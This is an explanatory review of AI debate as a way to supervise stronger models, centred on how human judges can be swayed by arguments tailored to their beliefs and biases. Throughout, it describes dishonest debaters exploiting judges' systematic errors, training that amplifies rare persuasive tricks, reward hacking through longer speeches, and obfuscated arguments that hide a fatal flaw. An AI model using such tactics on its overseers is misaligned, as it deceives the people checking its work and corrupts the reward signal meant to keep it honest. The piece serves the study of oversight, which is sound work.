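# How vulnerable human judges in AI debate are to persuasion tailored to them

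## How AI debate works and what tailoring to a judge means

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people responsible for them. Two models argue for opposing answers to a question, a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and the verdict becomes the reward used to train the models. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method with a human judge in mind. Each judge has her own opinions, habits and blind spots, and training on her verdicts will reinforce whatever persuades her.

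### Why people cannot simply grade the answers

Developers already train language models on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted scores. The raters don't need to be able to do the task themselves, but they must be able to tell good work from bad. Irving and colleagues give the example of a robot doing a backflip, which a person may be unable to control but can easily recognise as good or bad. Raters often can't make that judgement about a long proof or a plan for a city's transport.

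*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives several reasons why people may answer questions poorly. A question about malpractice may take expert knowledge of both medicine and law. Designing the best transit system may take more computation than a person can do. Quick answers also tend to come from snap judgement, which is prone to bias. A model trained on human data can therefore give plausible but wrong answers without intending to deceive, because it may have "no notion of truth separate from what answers humans say are best".

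Collecting more ratings averages out raters' random errors but not their systematic ones. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how the mistakes that survive training are the ones reviewers were least likely to catch. For example, if reviewers of research reports always catch arithmetic slips but hardly ever notice a badly chosen control group, training on their approval removes the slips but leaves the bad control groups, or even encourages them if they make the results look cleaner.

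Scalable oversight refers to methods by which people, or weaker trusted models, supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check themselves. Debate is one such method. It starts from the observation that people can often recognise a flaw once somebody points it out, even if they would never have found it themselves. But the criticism may also be wrong, so it too must be open to criticism. Irving and colleagues give the example of two models advising a person on a holiday. One recommends Alaska and the other Bali, and she leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The first model replies that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali, so she leans back towards Alaska. The second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. She can follow both points even though she hadn't thought of them herself. Whether such exchanges favour the truth depends on whether it is harder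 to lie than to refute a lie.

### One debate, from question to reward

In an invented example, two copies of one model, Alice and Bob, debate whether a certain drug prevents second heart attacks. The right answer is no, because in a trial of 12,000 patients, those on the drug did no better than those on a placebo. The judge has no medical training, and she has not read the trial.

In the original proposal, each debater states the answer it prefers, and both may state the same one. Experimenters usually assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one instead, so that they can count how often judges choose correctly. Here Alice gets "yes" and Bob gets "no".

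In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. Both debaters wrote at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds, and the researchers prepared every debate in both orders to offset any preference for the first or second speaker. Alice might open with the drug's effect on cholesterol and a well-known cardiologist's endorsement, and Bob with the trial. Each would then spend the remaining turns on the other's weak points. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) gave the judge a larger role. She began by stating how probable she found each answer, could question the debaters between rounds, and decided when to end the debate.

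At the end of a debate, the judge names a winner or gives a final probability for each answer, and that verdict is converted into a reward, the score a model receives in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models this way in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, though with a weaker model as the judge instead of a person. One debater, Alice, solved a mathematics problem, and the other, Bob, criticised the solution. The researchers sampled the judge eight times. If *r* is the share of votes for Alice, Alice receives *r* and Bob receives 1 − *r*, so six votes out of eight give Alice 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The two rewards always add up to one, so each side can gain only at the other's expense. Training then makes the moves that earned high rewards more likely in later debates.

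People are too slow to judge every debate in a training run. Irving and colleagues suggested having them judge a sample and training a reward predictor on their verdicts to judge the rest. A debater trained "on human judges" may therefore be judged mostly by the predictor during training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) similarly presents debate as a protocol for labelling rewards, an alternative to expensive human labels and to machine labels that models can exploit.

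The formula has no term for truth, which affects the reward only through its effect on the judge. Kenton and colleagues deliberately kept the correct answers to their problems out of debate training and used them only to evaluate the results. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe. They therefore have to assume that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough, and they restrict the system to topics on which they expect people to have less systematic bias.

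### Consultancy, the usual comparison

To find out what the opponent contributes, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong. The judge asks the AI questions and then decides whether to accept its answer. As a consultant, Alice could dwell on the cardiologist and never mention the trial, so the judge would have to think to ask for one.

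Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a rater faces an expert she can neither trust nor check. They doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge got the same amount of text per round as in a debate. When people played the experts, judges were right 84% of the time in debates and 74% in consultancies. The researchers found no difference in accuracy when GPT-4 was the expert. Consultancy is a weak baseline, since the experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, and they also tested consultants that argued for the answer they would have given themselves. The judges, which were models, found these consultants equally convincing whether their choice was right or wrong. When an opponent argued the other side,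 the judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices and somewhat worse at accepting right ones.

Most experiments on AI persuasion resemble consultancy, because one speaker tries to persuade a listener and no opponent responds. A large effect in such an experiment may not carry over to a debate.

### What "tailored" can mean

The judge in the drug debate might distrust statistics because she has seen too many of them overturned, and she might trust experts whose names she can look up.

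Alice can exploit her without knowing any of this, because general exploitation uses weaknesses that most judges share. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tried four such tricks in debates about detective stories: greater length, anchoring the reader on early information, logical fallacies, and jargon. If Alice used these tricks, she would write long speeches about the heart, full of jargon, whoever the judge was.

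Tailoring an argument to a group requires a little knowledge about its members. If Alice's instructions mentioned that the judges were retired nurses, she might talk about what staff see on the wards. That is a reasonable guess about what persuades nurses, but it may be wrong for this particular judge. In individual tailoring, Alice fits the argument to what she knows or guesses about this one judge, so she drops the percentages and puts the cardiologist's name, hospital and years of practice in the first sentence.

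General exploitation, tailoring to a group and tailoring to an individual can all produce the same words. Alice might have led with the cardiologist without knowing who was judging, because famous names impress a lot of people. Swapping the judge would show which kind she used. If Alice would say the same thing to anyone, it is general exploitation. If her speech changes only when the new judge comes from a different group, it is tailoring to a group. If it changes from one nurse to the next, it is individual tailoring. A transcript alone rarely shows which it is, so an experiment on individual tailoring needs to compare tailored arguments with arguments that a debater wrote without information about the judge.

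### How a model could come to know its judge

The simplest way for a debater to learn about its judge is to be told. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) did this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using questions that have no settled answer, many of them moral dilemmas. Before choosing a side, a model read a description of its judge that the researchers had written to clash with the model's own views, such as a vindictive judge inclined towards vigilante justice. The models tended to pick the side the described judge would favour, which is evidence that debaters adapt to a judge when given a description. The experiment did not test whether adapting wins votes, because the model that judged the debates did not play the described character and was instructed to stay objective. In their 2026 experiment with human judges, the same group recorded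 each judge's prior beliefs but did not share them with the debaters.

A debater can also infer what its judge is like from what she writes or asks. The protocol of Michael and colleagues makes this easy, since the debaters see the judge's probabilities and read her comments after each round. The researchers count this as a strength, with some reason. If the judge writes that she doesn't trust percentages and wants to know which doctors agree, both Alice and Bob learn what kind of evidence is still missing. Judges in the researchers' experiment had little prior conviction to reveal, because the questions were about obscure science fiction stories. In 91% of debates, the judge started between 45% and 55%. A judge with views on medicine or politics would reveal more in a debate on those subjects.

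The last way to tailor arguments requires no information about the judge during the debate. If training makes winning arguments more likely, the debater learns to argue in ways the judge prefers. When Kenton and colleagues first trained debaters without a word limit, the critic's speeches grew much longer and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge model favored longer speeches. Researchers call this judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right.

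The habits a model learns from such training depend on who judged the debates. If one person had judged them all, the habits would fit her individually, even if nobody had ever described her to the model. Verdicts from thousands of people, or from a predictor fitted to them, mostly reward what works on average, which is general exploitation. The routes can also combine when training teaches a model to adapt to a judge during a debate. Over many debates with different judges, a model might learn to start naming doctors when a judge complains about percentages. It would then have a general skill of reading judges that it could use on someone it had never met.

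### Swayed and misled

Presentation sways a judge whenever it changes her verdict, but it misleads her only when it moves her to the wrong answer. Bob, the honest debater, can tailor his argument too. People often confuse swaying with misleading, perhaps because they imagine only the liar doing the tailoring. If Bob recites the trial's figures, this judge will dismiss his argument even though it is sound. If he instead names the professor who ran the trial and quotes the professor's conclusion that the drug does not work, the judge will listen and tailoring will have swayed her to the right verdict.

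Tailoring can sway a judge's decisions without lowering her average accuracy. Suppose, as a made-up example, that she is right in 70% of debates when neither side tailors, and that tailoring raises the chance she picks the side using it by ten percentage points. She is then right 60% of the time when only the false side tailors and 80% when only the true side does. If the two cases are equally common, her average is still 70%. An experimenter who measured only how much tailoring moved her would report a sizeable effect, even though she had become no less accurate. Her accuracy falls if the false side has more access to tailoring or gains more from it. For example, if both sides tailor, and the false side gains ten points while the true side gains four, her accuracy drops to 64%.

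Liu and colleagues built their experiment around this distinction. They gave each trick sometimes to the side accusing the real culprit and sometimes to the side accusing an innocent suspect. Across 369 participants, the tricks moved verdicts towards the side using them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Because that side was sometimes right, this does not mean 8.6 extra errors per hundred debates. The figure may also somewhat overstate the tricks' effect, since the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had already shifted at least one of six model judges. Still, the effect appeared without any personalisation and with an opponent arguing back.

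Because of confirmation bias, a judge who already holds the false view may be easier to move in that direction. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), truthful arguments should have a systematic advantage in persuading the judge for debate to work. Tailoring matters to the extent that it reduces that advantage. It could do so even if both sides were equally good at it. In a turn of 100 words, any words used to please the judge leave fewer for discussing the trial, and with less evidence she would come closer to guessing.

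People disagree about how worrying tailored persuasion is. Some think the opposing debater protects the judge, because an equally able opponent can expose false claims that tailoring makes more persuasive. Others think debaters trained on the judge's verdicts will learn to exploit the judge, because their training rewards only winning. Still others accept that judges have weaknesses but think knowing the individual judge adds little to the techniques that already work on almost everyone.

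## The case that a competing debater protects the judge

Alice can praise the cardiologist and hope the judge never hears about the trial. But Bob is rewarded only if he beats her, so he has an incentive to bring up the trial. The optimistic view of debate relies on this rivalry and assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this claim as empirical, so it could hold for some questions and judges but not others. Where it holds, a debater who is free to choose its answer does best by choosing the true one and arguing for it as convincingly as it can, since its opponent could easily win by refuting a lie.

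### Why honesty should win

Irving and colleagues give an example with prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 80,000 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them all. Bob asks Alice to state the number in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 80,000, so at least one of them is false, and Bob picks that half. Alice splits it again, Bob again picks a false half, and after about twenty rounds they are arguing over whether one particular number is prime. The judge can check that herself, and until then she has only had to add. Alice can't avoid this outcome, because defending a false total always requires her to give a false count for at least one half.

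The general result comes from complexity theory, which classes problems by the time and memory it takes to solve them. Let H be the judge's procedure, which has to be quick, and let H(q, x, y) = 1 mean that on question q she sides with Alice after Alice says x and Bob replies y. Alice can win a debate of two moves if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if she has a statement x that survives every possible reply y. A judge who grades a single answer has only the "there is an x" part, and she can settle problems whose solutions are quick to check (the class NP). Longer debates add more alternating moves. With enough of them, and perfect play, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem lets the designer choose H to suit the problem, though. A developer who recruits a person as judge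 has to take her procedure as it is, including her distrust of percentages.

For debates in ordinary language before a human judge, the argument needs five premises:

1. The debaters' rewards are opposed, so neither gains by letting the other's lie pass.
2. The debaters are about equally able, so Bob can find the flaw in anything Alice can think up.
3. They can narrow their dispute, in the space they have, to a point the judge is able to decide.
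4. The judge decides that point on its merits and gives the win to whoever was right about it.
5. Training finds this way of playing and doesn't drift away from it.

Developers can directly give the two debaters opposed rewards. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both act honestly, but saw that the two could then agree on the same lie. Developers can also make the debaters equally able by having one model play both sides, though one side may still have the harder task. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, pointed out that the 2018 theory relied on an honest debater that could run exponentially long simulations, which no real system can do. They designed protocols in which the honest debater can win with a simulation of manageable length, even against a dishonest one that computes for exponentially longer.

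It is less certain that training would keep debaters honest. Two debaters might both become honest, then lose the skill of exposing lies because they no longer meet any. One of them could then start lying again without being caught. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that ruled this out, but they were hopeful because programs had become very strong at Go and chess by playing against themselves.

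Tailoring mainly threatens the premise that the judge decides the disputed point on its merits, because a tailored argument gives her some other reason to pick a side.

### How the optimists answer tailoring

Irving and colleagues themselves raise the objection that Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind if Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already believes. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion, which is called belief bias. Bob's best refutation may also start from premises that both debaters accept but the judge rejects, such as that the trial's figures can be trusted.

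One answer is that Bob can expose the pandering. Irving and colleagues consider the extreme case of a very capable AI that tries to talk the judge into doing something dangerous. They propose keeping each statement short, so that the manipulation takes several turns and Bob can win by pointing it out. Bob can also point out milder tricks, for example by telling the judge that Alice brought up the cardiologist because the judge had said she trusts names, and that the cardiologist has never studied this drug. This works best when the pandering hides something the judge can check. If Bob can say only that Alice is telling the judge what she wants to hear, he gives the judge no reason to think the answer is false, and he may annoy her.

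Bob can also tailor his arguments to the judge, since he is a copy of the same model and has the same information about her. Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters will tell the truth "in the most convincing manner possible", which would include fitting it to the listener. If both sides do this equally well, the strength of their cases should again decide the debate. That depends on whether the judge's belief bias is easier to reduce than to amplify. Irving and colleagues expect skilled debaters to work on this bias, which they say would help in that case and hurt otherwise.

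Their own small experiment is relevant, although its judge was a program that recognises handwritten digits, not a person. The program named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels of an image. The researchers then had two debaters take turns revealing pixels, one for the true digit and one for a false digit that it had to name in advance. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images, even though both debaters could predict the judge's responses about as well as any debater could. Before each move, they tried out thousands of continuations on the same program.

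The lies that succeeded clustered around a few confusions, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. The rules probably made these lies hard to rebut. Debaters could reveal only lit pixels, so the honest side couldn't point to the dark spot where an 8 would have had a stroke. The result supports the idea that tailoring on both sides cancels out, but it also shows that a judge can be left with a blind spot even when both debaters are well informed. Neither debater could misdescribe a pixel, a restriction that debates in ordinary language don't have.

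### The first experiments with human judges

Debate did poorly in early tests with people. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used questions from the QuALITY dataset about stories of roughly 5,000 words, most of them science fiction. Writers who knew the story wrote an argument for the right answer and another for a wrong one, each with up to three short excerpts. The researchers then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between the answers, during which they could also look at the story. The workers did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the excerpts. Adding the arguments to the excerpts brought no improvement.

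Those writers had not answered each other, so the group added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Professional writers attacked the earlier arguments, and 16 judges picked for their skill had up to five minutes per judgement. Judges were right 74.8% of the time when they saw the story and excerpts, 72.8% when they also saw the arguments, and 72.2% when they saw the rebuttals as well. These differences were not statistically significant. When the researchers penalised wrong answers more than abstentions, the arguments still made no reliable difference.

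In both experiments the judges could open the story, and they may have learned more from skimming it than from the debaters. Michael and colleagues showed judges only quotations that the debaters had selected and the software had verified as genuine. Each extra round slightly lowered the judges' score. Twelve of the 19 participants came from New York University's debate team. When people played the experts, judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04). Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived their judges 40% of the time.

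With GPT-4 as the expert, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 kept repeating quotations, seldom engaged with its opponent, and was bad at deceiving judges, who chose the right answer in 87% of the consultancies in which it defended a wrong one. Judges were therefore right more often with skilled human experts than with GPT-4 in debates, but less often in consultancies. An optimist about debate would expect this pattern, because skill helps a lone consultant hide evidence, whereas in a debate it also helps the opponent find it. However, both gaps were only about six points, and the human experts differed from GPT-4 in more than skill.

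Michael and colleagues also tagged each debate that judges got wrong with one or more causes. In 46%, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, which better debaters might correct. In 29%, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition the judge held. That is only about seven debates, but in each of them a capable opponent was present and did not prevent the judge's mistake.

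### Selecting arguments for persuasiveness

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got AI debaters to help human judges by making the debaters more persuasive. They used the same kind of questions and again hid the story from the judges. In the main test, 21 people made 953 judgements on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

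The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. At each turn, a debater wrote 16 candidate arguments. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which had not seen the story, read each candidate beside a dummy reply that simply asserted the opponent was wrong. The researchers put the candidate that made this copy favour the debater's answer most strongly into the debate. They therefore selected arguments for their effect on a language model, without considering the preferences of the 21 human judges or of people in general.

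The researchers tested how persuasiveness affects judges' accuracy by running a tournament between 20 debaters of different strengths, with models as judges. They rated each debater by how often it won, whether or not it was right. When two copies of the same debater argued, the judge was more accurate if that debater had a higher rating. But more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate.

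The selection step picks the argument most persuasive to GPT-4-Turbo for both sides, but the two sides have different material to choose from. A debater with the right answer can often find a passage that plainly supports it, and the best of its 16 arguments will probably include that passage. Its opponent has to rely on passages that look helpful out of context, and the honest debater can then supply the context. The quotations seem to have mattered a great deal. Khan and colleagues found that stronger debaters used more genuine quotations, and that model judges were most accurate when debaters could offer only quotations and least accurate when they could offer only prose.

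A consultant has no opponent to supply the missing context. Khan and colleagues also suggest that models trained to be honest start out arguing well for right answers and badly for wrong ones, so selection improves the false arguments more. The judge doesn't know which kind she is reading. The same training may also have made debate look more effective than it is, because the models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. The researchers chose plausible wrong answers to reduce this, but a model more willing to argue for falsehoods might have defended them better.

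One of their side experiments comes close to testing tailoring. Heavier selection of arguments raised accuracy more when the judge model itself selected them than when a different model, GPT-4-Base, did. This seems to show that arguments fitted to a particular judge made that judge more accurate, provided both debaters had them. But GPT-4-Base also strongly favoured answers in certain positions, so it may just have been bad at picking arguments.

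The evidence linking persuasiveness to accuracy is much more limited for human judges. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were less accurate with two weaker debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo. But the two weaker debaters gave very similar results, even though model judges had rated them far apart. The researchers took this as a sign that people and models differ in what persuades them. If so, debaters that had practised on the human judges might have found weaknesses that GPT-4-Turbo doesn't have.

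### Other tasks, and debaters trained to win

The benefits shrink outside the hidden-story tests. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with models as judges. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but it clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only where the debaters held a text the judge couldn't see. On tasks without a hidden text, judges weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing from the debate. An opponent may thus protect a judge from a dishonest adviser and still leave the judge no better off than with no advice. Stronger debaters raised accuracy only slightly, and choosing the most persuasive of four arguments made no substantial difference.

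Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, varied the strength of the judge and the debaters separately, again using only models. On most of their question sets, results improved as the judge got stronger and stayed flat as the debaters got stronger. This eases the worry that stronger debaters will overwhelm their judge, as long as they compete and don't collude. But human judges won't improve from one model generation to the next. For debaters 400 Elo points above their overseer, a gap at which the stronger chess player would expect to win about ten games in eleven, Engels and colleagues estimated only a 51.7% chance of successful oversight.

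In all these experiments, the researchers prompted models to debate or picked among their arguments. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) instead trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, by having it debate copies of itself and rewarding it according to the judge's confidence in its side. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had tuned on human verdicts from the experiments of Michael and Khan. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points during training, although the researchers never rewarded the debaters for it.

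After training, the debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story. Consultants trained in a similar way tended to quote less, and they repeated themselves. The researchers then showed both kinds of argument to a second judge, GPT-4o. Debaters that did well with the first judge also did well with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was much weaker (0.51). Some of what the consultants had learned apparently worked only on the judge they were trained with. This is the best early evidence that an opponent discourages a model from learning one judge's quirks. However, both judges were models made by the same company, so they may share weaknesses that people lack and may lack some that people have.

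Rebuttals contributed surprisingly little. The judge was right in 77% of debates, and in 75% of cases when it read two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments, so most of the gain came from reading both cases. Arnesen and colleagues couldn't tell whether their debaters rebutted badly or the judge ignored good rebuttals, and the newer models used for debate training in 2026 may do better. Still, the hope that Bob will expose Alice's pandering depends on rebuttal, so these results give it little support. They give more support to the idea that Bob can make an equally attractive case of his own.

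### Judges with nothing to pander to

The experiments with hidden stories made it easy for an honest debater to persuade the judge, because she had no opinion about the characters and accepted the certified quotations as genuine. In the drug debate, Bob can quote the trial word for word and the judge may still dismiss it because she distrusts that kind of source. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments depended on evidence the judge could trust. Without it, they write, the dishonest debater could invent a different story.

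No one gave the debaters information about the individual human judge, either. Michael and colleagues kept participants' identities secret until a debate was over, so their debaters could learn about a judge only from her probabilities and comments. Khan and colleagues found that accuracy was the same whether or not a person asked questions between rounds. If the debaters used those questions to tailor their arguments, it made no difference on average. But questions about the plot of a story reveal little about what sort of argument a person falls for.

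Michael and colleagues say they did not test judges with strong prior views or confirmation bias, which some human-judge experiments in 2025 and 2026 did. They also foresee debaters that know about their judge. In their experiment, the right answer was the one the question's author had marked. But someone who brings her own question to a debate system may leave part of it open, and the debaters would then have to learn about her situation, goals and values, from a user profile or from what she tells them. Michael and colleagues warn that a debater could use this knowledge to persuade her to accept a framing of the question that leads to an answer against her interests. The opposing debater would have the same profile and could object to the framing, but would benefit from objecting only if she was willing to listen.

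## The case that trained debaters will exploit their judge

The judge will accept some of Alice's falsehoods even when Bob objects, and she earns a reward each time. Pessimists about debate expect thousands of such rewards to turn a rare mistake by the judge into a common one. They therefore put little trust in experiments whose debaters never trained on the judge's verdicts.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. It could lead a biased judge to unbiased verdicts if she is willing to adjust once someone reveals the bias, but it could make her more biased if she gladly accepts whatever confirms it. The best strategy against the second kind of judge "might be quite malicious". Debate may therefore work only for judges above some level of ability. Irving and Askell offer this only as an intuition. They did not know whether people are above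 that level, which might differ widely between questions.

*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) lists five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased and context-dependent judgement, disputed values, limited attention, limited counterfactual reasoning, and too little expertise to verify answers. Context dependence matters most for tailoring, because if a judge's verdict changes with how the question is framed, a debater can change it without offering new evidence.

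### How training finds a rare error

Training can teach debaters to exploit only the judge's systematic errors. Suppose the judge in the drug debate misreads one speech in ten because she is tired. Alice wins a few debates she should have lost, but no type of speech gains more than another, so training has no tactic to reinforce. If the judge instead dismisses every argument that rests on percentages, a debater who steers the dispute towards percentages will keep winning, and training will reinforce that tactic.

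Training can quickly make a rare trick common. In a hypothetical example, Alice always defends the false answer. One in a thousand of her openings contains a trick that wins 90% of the time, while her other openings win 30%, so the judge is right in about 70% of debates. In each round of training, openings become more common in proportion to how often they win, which triples the odds that Alice uses the trick. After seven rounds, she uses it in 69% of debates, and the judge's accuracy has fallen to 29%. Before training, the trick lowered the judge's accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, far too little for an experimenter to notice.

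The calculation assumes that Bob learns nothing in those seven rounds. But his training rewards any reply that defeats the trick, and if a good reply exists, he may find it just as fast. He won't find one if the judge's error is to reject the only sound reply. Alice also has to try the trick by chance first, because training can't reinforce a speech she has never made. She might therefore not discover a very rare error in a short training run.

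Irving and Askell suggest that a model could learn to phrase policy arguments in coded racial language simply because it makes them sound more convincing. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found that self-play raised a model judge's pass rate for mathematics answers from 72% to 94%, while the share of answers that were correct stayed at 20%.

### Average and worst-case accuracy

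Irving's post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) states the difficulty more exactly. Suppose the human judge is wrong on at most a share ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, such as the questions people normally face, and nobody knows which ones she gets wrong. Trained debaters choose what to dispute, so the questions that reach the judge follow a different distribution, which might lie mostly inside the share she gets wrong. A small ε on ordinary questions therefore doesn't guarantee safety.

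If debaters bring up each question at most *r* times as often as it occurs in μ, the judge is wrong at most *r*ε of the time. With ε = 1%, debaters that favour her weak spots by a factor of five still leave her right at least 95% of the time. With a factor of 60, she could be wrong in 60% of debates. An experiment with untrained debaters may give a fair estimate of ε, but it can't measure *r*, which depends on what the debaters learn later.

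In 2019, Irving and Askell wanted to know whether the *winning* strategy is honest for a given task and judge. They warned that honesty might win in an experiment with randomly picked debaters only because none of them had practised lying to that judge. Letting debaters practise and keeping those that win most often helps, but a better strategy might still exist.

Experiments in which people play the dishonest debater may also make debate look safer than it is, because people have trouble lying fluently at speed and language models don't. Irving and Askell built a game in which two people argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal a single pixel to the judge. The honest player usually won. But the judge could have ruined the game by asking both players to name as many details of the picture as possible in 15 seconds, because the liar would have struggled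 to invent them that quickly.

Carro and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their 2026 results with human judges. Their debaters argued for statements fixed in advance by the researchers, so the results measure average accuracy over those statements. A debater free to choose its claims can deliberately pick one that the judge gets wrong. By Carro and colleagues' account, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that it is crucial for judges to be reliable in the worst case, over all the claims an adversary could reach.

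The safety case by Buhl and colleagues has to close the same gap. They suggest testing judges in trial debates on subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can check the verdicts. But they concede that good judgement there may not carry over to questions without checkable answers, and that judges may have unknown biases. They also don't know how much systematic error would be acceptable. A model that simulates human verdicts adds errors of its own, which debaters could exploit too. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They treat the remaining errors as if the system had chosen them to do as much harm as possible, so they limit the case to settings where a few errors can't cause a disaster.

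### How one wrong ruling can decide a whole debate

In a recursive debate, the debaters repeatedly split a disputed claim, as in the prime-counting example. The judge rules only on the last claim, and her ruling settles the original question. This spares her from reading an enormous argument, but if she rules wrongly, no other rulings can outweigh the mistake.

Suppose Bob supports his answer about the drug by claiming that the researchers assigned patients to the drug or the placebo at random, that nearly all the patients took their pills, and that 6% of each group had a second heart attack. His argument needs all three claims, so Alice has to overturn only one. She disputes the percentages, and a judge who distrusts statistics sides with her. If the judge had weighed the three claims together, she might have accepted Bob's answer despite doubting one of them.

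Alice can exploit the same error when she is the one making the argument. She builds the argument so that its false step is one this judge will accept, and Bob loses even though he disputes that step.

A longer argument is more likely to contain such an error. If the judge is wrong about 1% of small claims, and her errors are independent, an argument with 100 claims contains at least one error 63% of the time, and an argument with 300 claims does 95% of the time. A challenger who picked a claim at random would hit an error in only one debate out of a hundred, but one who knew the judge's weaknesses could pick a claim she gets wrong. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* is relevant to tailoring for this reason. According to Carro and colleagues, it shows that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win.

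The final verdict can be wrong even when the judge has made no mistake. Buhl and colleagues point out that a debater might define one term differently in different claims. Alice could say that the drug works, meaning that it lowers cholesterol. She could then say that people who take a heart drug that works have fewer heart attacks, now meaning a drug that protects the heart. A judge who sees only one of these claims will rightly accept it. AISI notes that human debaters also won through ambiguous language in early experiments at OpenAI.

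### Flaws that neither debater can find

In those experiments, described in *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with human debaters and judges and changed the rules several times to fix faults they had found. Even after these changes, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated-arguments problem and had no solution to it.

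The optimistic case assumes that Bob can find the flaw in anything Alice says. He could in the prime-counting debate, because he could count the primes in each half himself. Suppose instead that Alice defends the drug with a hundred technical claims about the chemistry of the heart that all look sound. Bob knows from the trial that her conclusion is false, so at least one of the claims must be false, but he can't tell which. If only one is false and the rules make him dispute a claim instead of citing the trial, he has a 1% chance of picking the false one at random. Otherwise the judge examines a true claim and correctly sides with Alice on it.

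Bob could object to any long argument, including a correct one, by saying that some step is bound to be wrong. If each of a hundred steps is independently 99% likely to be true, the whole argument is sound 37% of the time, so a judge who rejected every such argument would also reject the sound ones.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe the strategy as breaking an easy question into hard or even intractable parts. Because it arose in the human experiments without anyone designing it, they think debaters are likely to settle on it in some settings. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) explains that the original theory did not run into this problem because it gave debaters unlimited computing power. They could therefore find the flawed part even if that took much more computation than creating the parts.

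It is unclear how often debaters could do this. Barnes has since pointed out that an obfuscated argument must spread the probability of error over many small claims, and that this may often be hard. An obfuscated argument that succeeds doesn't depend on any weakness of the judge, but it leaves Bob unable to show her who is right, so her verdict may depend more on presentation.

### A simple model of the disagreement

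Let *p* be the probability that the judge's verdict is correct, and suppose that

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *t* + *h* − *d*.

The left side is the log-odds of a correct verdict, which is zero when the judge is as likely to be wrong as right and rises as she becomes more reliable. On the right, *t* is the advantage truth has without tailoring. The honest side gains *h* by tailoring its arguments to the judge, and the dishonest side gains *d*.

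With *t* = 1, equal tailoring cancels out and the judge is right 73% of the time. If the dishonest side gains 0.8 more than the honest side, she is right 55% of the time, and if it gains 1.5 more, 38%. She does worse than a coin whenever the difference between *d* and *h* is greater than *t*. A larger advantage of truth leaves her more room:

| Extra gain of the dishonest side (*d* − *h*) | Judge correct if *t* = 1 | Judge correct if *t* = 2 |
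|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 88% |
| 0.8 | 55% | 77% |
| 1.5 | 38% | 62% |

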